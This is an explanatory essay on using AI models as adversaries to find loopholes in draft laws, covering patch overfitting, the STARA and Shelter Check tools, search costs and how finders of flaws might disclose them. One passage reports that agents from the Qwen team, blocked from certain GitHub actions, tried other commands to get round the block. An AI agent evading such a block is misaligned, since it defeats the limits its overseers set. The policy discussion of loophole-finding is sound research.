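After four rounds of patching, the first adversary finds 90% fewer flaws, but the held-back adversary finds only 22% fewer (14, down from 18). The gap of 68 percentage points is only a rough measure of overfitting, because some of the 14 may be new flaws that the patches created. The team should therefore compare them with the original 18.

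The first adversary's result is weak evidence on its own, because the drafters patched exactly the loopholes it reported. Some gap between the two adversaries' counts is therefore normal, even when every patch is good. It is worrying that the held-back adversary's count stops falling after the second round while the first adversary's keeps dropping.

The held-back adversary should come from a different company and also search differently. Liu and colleagues had a model sort strategies by type. About half of the labels for the trained model's strategies concerned thresholds, and only 1% concerned information that one side has and the other lacks. When the researchers asked for a loophole and told the model to think step by step, the information type made up 45% of the labels. A rule patched only against the first search might handle thresholds well but remain weak on disclosure.

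Models share blind spots, so more than 14 flaws could remain, and a human lawyer who hasn't seen any of the reports would be a better final check.

A held-back adversary also stops being independent once drafters act on its results. If they patch the 14 flaws, they need a new adversary to test the next version. Even using its counts to decide when to stop revising makes it slightly less independent, so a careful team would save one more adversary, or the lawyer, for a single test of the final text.

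### When to stop, and what to patch

The drafters in the example should have stopped after round 2, because later patches tripled the number of harmless cases caught without reducing the held-back adversary's count. Researchers who train models use the same approach, called early stopping.

Dai and colleagues stopped after at most two rounds of repair, as a compromise between cost and benefit, rather than continuing until the adversary failed. They then trained on every task, including those whose rubrics the adversary could still beat. They adopted a rewrite only if a fresh attack did worse against it than against the old version. Drafters could apply the same test to each change they make to a rule.

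Some reports don't require a patch, such as those about schemes that cost more than obeying the rule or gaps that legislators left on purpose.

Liu and colleagues call for patches that target the mechanism of a loophole. AI developers face the same problem with their own agents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the AI risk research institute MIRI, describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

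A drafter can find the mechanism by describing the flaw without any details of the scheme. In the invented example, a company avoided a compute rule by sharing a model's training with its subsidiary. Described without the subsidiary, the flaw is that the duty depends on how much training one developer did, while the danger depends on the finished model. A patch for that flaw might put the duty on whoever first releases a model whose total training exceeds the threshold. This would cover subsidiaries, contractors and partners, but not a university that makes a small change to a model already on the market.

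It would also create a new loophole, because a company could report on a weak early version and then greatly improve it. The drafters would have to say how much a model must change to count as new. A patch aimed at the mechanism reduces the number of variants that get through, but it still needs testing.

Drafters can test a patch for overfitting by having another model write ten schemes that share the original loophole's cause but differ in their details, and pair each with a harmless project that looks similar. They keep the patch if it catches most schemes and allows most harmless projects. They can also group the adversary's reports by mechanism. Liu and colleagues had a model strip 781 strategies of their subject matter and found that the strategies fell into only 167 patterns. If reports from several rounds share a pattern, the earlier patches probably missed the cause.

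### Review after adoption

Drafters can't fully simulate how companies will try to avoid a rule, but regulators can look for signs of avoidance in the data they collect. For example, if many developers report training runs just below a threshold, some are probably trying to stay under it. Regulators can also rerun the AI search for gaps whenever a much stronger model appears, since a rule patched against the models of 2026 may have gaps that only later models can find.

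They should keep the original test cases for these reviews, as Rhodes kept the original checklists, and add new cases separately. Otherwise they can't tell whether a worse result is due to a better adversary or a change in the test.

A review is useful only if someone can act on it. After a review, for example, officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold but not lower it, so tightening the rule would take another act of Congress. When a company revises its safety framework, an adversary could list the situations where the old version would have required a delay but the new one would not.

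## Who already has such tools, and who gains as they get cheaper?

Few tools are built for officials who want to test a rule this way, before or after they adopt it. Governments already use AI on legal texts, but mostly to search, compare or draft them, not to look for ways around them.

### Tools that search, compare and draft

Researchers at Stanford University built the best-documented tool, the Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA. It searches a body of law for every provision that matches a description, such as "creates a federal crime". Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, describe how it works:

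1. Software splits the law into passages of about 1,000 words.
2. It attaches the headings, definitions and opening words that each passage depends on, which may be many pages away.
3. A keyword filter removes passages that are clearly irrelevant.
4. A language model reads each remaining passage and decides whether it matches.

STARA found 1,983 criminal provisions in federal law, 514 more than the fullest earlier list. It found 99.8% of the crimes on that list, and 98% of a sample of 50 of its finds were correct. With only the raw text and basic instructions, the model's precision was 58%. Better instructions raised that to 76%, and the context attached in the second step raised it to 98%. An AI adversary that reads a bill clause by clause would probably need the same help, since many loopholes depend on a definition elsewhere.

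STARA makes more mistakes on harder questions. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two commercial tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about states' unemployment insurance laws, with answers taken from tables that federal attorneys spend over six months compiling. STARA was right 83% of the time, compared with 64% for a tool from LexisNexis and 58% for one from Westlaw. Answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. Some of STARA's apparent errors were omissions by the attorneys, and correcting for these raises its score to 92%. The researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, didn't recheck the commercial tools in the same way, so 83% is the fairer figure for comparison.

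San Francisco has used STARA to change its laws. The city's codes and resolutions run to nearly 16 million words, and STARA found 528 reports that they require officials to write. City lawyers then asked each department which reports were still useful. One requirement was for a report every two years on zones for newspaper racks, which no longer exist. The City Attorney proposed deleting 140 of the requirements and modifying 34 (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology*, 2025).

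The legislature took much longer than the software. According to *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), the city needed about two months to get from the idea to a draft ordinance. The Board of Supervisors took another 13 months to pass it, by seven votes to four. Some supervisors thought the package was too large, and one admitted relying on AI to understand it. Ho and colleagues put the number of changes in the final version at 174, the same as in the proposal, but they also report that supervisors asked to reinstate some of the reports, so the true number may be lower.

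STARA only searched for reports and didn't decide which ones to cut. Ho and colleagues think AI is much less likely to make errors when it only searches, and they contrast STARA with federal tools that did more. One, at the Department of Veterans Affairs, valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The DOGE tool described earlier also went beyond searching by recommending which regulations to delete. An AI adversary has to make judgments too, so STARA's low error rates are a poor guide to the adversary's accuracy.

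The US House of Representatives has software for comparing texts. A typical bill is hard to follow because it tells the reader to strike some words from an existing law and insert others. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2024) describes a tool for this problem, "How a Bill Changes Current Law". It would be useful to a tester, because an AI adversary needs to read the law as it would stand after the bill passes. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2025) reported that the Library of Congress was trying out a program that finds bills with similar wording. A tester could use it to find other bills that have copied a flawed definition.

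Congressional staff also use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that House lawyers who correct these drafts complain that it takes longer than drafting a bill themselves. If they are right, they have less time to look for loopholes just when there are more drafts to check. Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots but not more advanced AI tools, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026). A Senate aide can therefore ask a chatbot to find loopholes in a bill but, unlike a lobbyist, probably can't run a long automated search.

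The TUM Legal Tech Group at the Technical University of Munich works with German federal and state ministries, and one of its projects concerns AI-supported drafting of tax law. A drafting tool can create loopholes as well as prevent them, so its drafts need testing as much as human ones do.

### Shelter Check

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed something like a spell checker for tax law. A judge, a congressional aide or a lawyer at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would upload a draft, and the software would list the tax schemes that the draft and existing law together made possible. The writer could then change the wording before anyone used the schemes.

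One of the paper's examples shows why people miss such schemes. In 1974 the IRS ruled that when a company uses its own shares to buy shares in another company, the shares it receives have a recorded cost of zero. This looked bad for taxpayers, because a lower cost means a larger taxable gain when they sell. But another provision taxed American companies on the recorded cost of certain US property that their foreign subsidiaries acquired. The accounting firm PwC combined the two rules. A foreign subsidiary with a lot of cash gave the cash and some of its own shares to a new American subsidiary. In return it received shares in the new subsidiary with a supposed cost of zero, so the parent company claimed that it owed no tax on bringing the money home. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006.

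Checking one new text is much easier than searching the whole of tax law. Suppose there are 100,000 existing legal documents, and each scheme combines two of them. A new ruling creates 100,000 pairs to check. The existing documents form

100,000 × 99,999 / 2 ≈ 5 billion

pairs, or about 50,000 times as many. In 2022 the researchers worried that large accounting and law firms could afford the bigger search more easily than the IRS or academics could. The firms might build a Shelter Check first and use it quietly for their best-paying clients.

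To guard against that, the researchers wanted taxpayers to report AI-found schemes to the IRS. Taxpayers already have to report some transactions because of how an adviser sold them, for instance on condition of secrecy. The new reporting category would cover schemes found with AI tools that the general public can't use. Without that limit, an adviser who did ordinary research on Westlaw and calculations in Excel might have to file a report.

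The limit now excludes too much. OpenAI's o1-preview, which produced the apparently new tax scheme described earlier, was publicly available at the time, so an adviser who found a scheme with it would not have had to report it. An adviser who found a scheme with a private tool could also avoid reporting it by getting a public chatbot to reproduce it. A reporting duty would be harder to avoid if it depended on the scheme rather than the tool. Under an AI law, for example, a developer that relied on a narrow reading of its duties to skip a safety test could be required to tell the regulator, whether a person or an AI had suggested that reading.

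Shelter Check has not become a product that drafters can use. In 2023 it was "very much a work in progress", according to Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters*. By 2025 the researchers had turned it into the set of 36 known schemes on which they tested models. They had originally planned to translate tax law into a logical form and search the combinations, but in the tests a model simply read the relevant law and wrote a scheme. It's impossible to say whether a large firm has built its own version, because the firm would have good reason to keep it secret.

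### What a search costs

Computing is now a small part of the cost of searching a law. San Francisco used STARA to list the city's commissions before using it to find required reports. Surani and colleagues estimate that the commission search cost $0.86, while paying people to do it would have cost about $3,000. The $0.86 covers 20 minutes' rent for two powerful processors, at $2.58 an hour for the pair, but not building STARA or having lawyers check the results.

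A search for loopholes in an AI bill would cost more, because the model has to reread a lot of text and reason about it. AI companies charge by the token, which is about three-quarters of a word. Prices vary between models and change often, so this estimate assumes $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. It also assumes that the bill and the laws it refers to total 150,000 words, or 200,000 tokens. The tester makes 60 separate requests, and the model writes 10,000 tokens for each, including its reasoning. These requests produce 100 different reports. For each report, a judge model reads all the law again and writes 5,000 tokens.

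| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 searches | 12 million | 0.6 million | $150 |
| 100 checks by a judge model | 20 million | 0.5 million | $225 |
| Total | 32 million | 1.1 million | $375 |

Suppose the judge model passes 40 reports, of which ten are real. As in the earlier tax example, an expert needs nine hours to confirm a real flaw and one hour to dismiss a false one, and charges $1,000 an hour. The expert's work takes 120 hours and costs $120,000, so the models account for 0.3% of the total. If the models cost ten times as much, or the expert charged a tenth as much, their share would still be only 3%. Cheaper models therefore won't save a careful drafter much money unless they also produce fewer false reports.

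A company that wants to avoid the law can spend much less on experts because it can stop at the first loophole that works. If it checks the same 40 reports in random order, it will dismiss about three false ones before it reaches a real one. That takes roughly 12 hours and costs $12,000, a tenth of what the drafter pays. The company may have to look further for a loophole that suits its business, but even a few times $12,000 is small compared with the cost of compliance. By one estimate mentioned earlier, bringing some systems into line with the EU's AI Act could cost €400,000.

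### Drafters and evaders with the same models

Drafters have the advantage of going first, since they can test and change a text before anyone else sees it. But they have to find every loophole, while an evader needs only one. Suppose a bill has 20 loopholes and the drafters have a 90% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance that they find all 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

Even if the drafters had a 99% chance of finding each loophole, they would miss at least one about 18% of the time. After the law passes, companies can keep searching for years with better models than the drafters had.

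Legislatures usually respond slowly. San Francisco took 13 months to agree to drop reports that its own departments considered useless, and closing a loophole that saves powerful companies money could take longer. Ringe and Folkerts, who found the German regulations with missing legal bases, believe that cheap legal reasoning could "jeopardize the functioning of today's legal systems". They say lawmakers would have to make legislation much more robust, perhaps by using advanced AI themselves. The worst case would be a legal zero-day of the kind Sadler and Sherburn describe, which would do its damage before a legislature could act. There are no well-documented cases yet of a company using a language model to find a loophole and then exploiting it, though a company that did so would be unlikely to disclose it.

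An evader who uses the same model as the drafters did will mostly find loopholes that the drafters have already closed. Models also share blind spots, which makes it hard to estimate how many flaws remain but means that an evader's model tends to miss the same loopholes as the drafters' model. This protection weakens when a better model comes out.

Drafters can also pool the loopholes they find. Once anyone reports a loophole, the legislature can close it for everybody, and other legislatures with similar laws can do the same. Evaders have to search separately and keep their results secret, because a popular scheme attracts attention. PwC sold its scheme to several clients, and the IRS revoked the ruling behind it after the scheme came to light.

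Courts and regulators can shut down only some schemes without new legislation. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe owners of exporting businesses who combined two tax breaks that Congress had created more than 20 years apart. One exempted certain export companies from tax, and the other let savings in a retirement account grow tax-free. The owners had their retirement accounts own the export companies. The IRS challenged this, but a federal appeals court allowed it because Congress had passed both provisions. Checking the later law against the earlier one before the vote could have revealed the combination.

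How long a loophole stays open usually matters much more than how much it costs to find. If a company saves *s* dollars a year for *t* years and spends *c* dollars on finding and using the loophole, its gain is

*st* − *c*.

Suppose a loophole saves a company $400,000 a year, after a one-time cost of $50,000. The company gains $1.95 million if the loophole stays open for five years, but only $350,000 if a regulator closes it after one. Lower model prices would reduce the $50,000 cost by a few hundred dollars at most.

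Cheap searches for loopholes probably help large companies least, including the few that build the most advanced AI models, because they could always afford good lawyers. Newspapers, campaign groups and small countries may gain more, because they can now test bills that they couldn't have paid lawyers to study. Medium-sized companies may gain too. That is a greater problem for rules that cover thousands of firms, such as rules for employers that use hiring software, because a regulator can't examine every firm's reading of the law.

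### Who should hear about a flaw

Researchers who find a flaw have to decide whom to tell. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 of their tax schemes with researchers at the IRS but published only five. Other researchers can see the remaining 31 only if they want to fight such schemes and sign an agreement. These limits are meant to keep the schemes away from people who would use AI to help taxpayers, and out of future models' training data, where they would spoil the test. Yet the researchers published the one apparently new scheme in full, along with the instructions that produced it.

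Ringe and Folkerts sorted the flaws they found by harm, and published a possible exploit for each one they considered safe to reveal. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't check their judgment. Withholding a flaw from the public also doesn't fix it, so if the law is already in force, the finder should tell the responsible ministry or regulator privately and give it time to act.

Nobody can exploit a loophole in a pending AI bill until it becomes law, so secrecy protects the public less than it would after enactment, and publicity can get the text changed while that is still easy. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked, the company promised to revise part of it within three days. Telling only the bill's sponsor is risky because the sponsor may ignore the report or want the loophole. A private report to the committee drafting the EU's technical standards would go to experts from companies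 that might use the loophole.

Publishing a flaw also has risks. If the legislature passes the bill unchanged, the report becomes a guide to evading the law. Opponents may use a long list of supposed flaws to defeat a good bill, even if most of the flaws aren't real. Unchecked reports would also add to the work of House lawyers, who already have to repair AI-written drafts. Whoever finds a flaw should therefore have a lawyer confirm it before sending it to anyone.

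After that, the finder could reasonably tell the sponsor, the committee members from both parties and the legislature's lawyers about the flaw at the same time, so that no single recipient can bury it. The finder could give them two weeks and then publish the flaw before the vote, whether or not they have fixed it. If the vote is only days away, it's better to publish at once. The main exception is a flaw the bill copied from a law already in force, such as a definition from California's act. Publishing it would also expose the flaw in the existing law, so the state's regulator should be told first.

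AI companies may find more of these flaws than anyone else, since they have the strongest models and will have to comply with the law. Because overreach costs them money and loopholes save it, they have good reason to tell legislators only about the overreach. A committee could ask every company that comments on an AI bill whether it has used a model to search the text for flaws, and request the full results.
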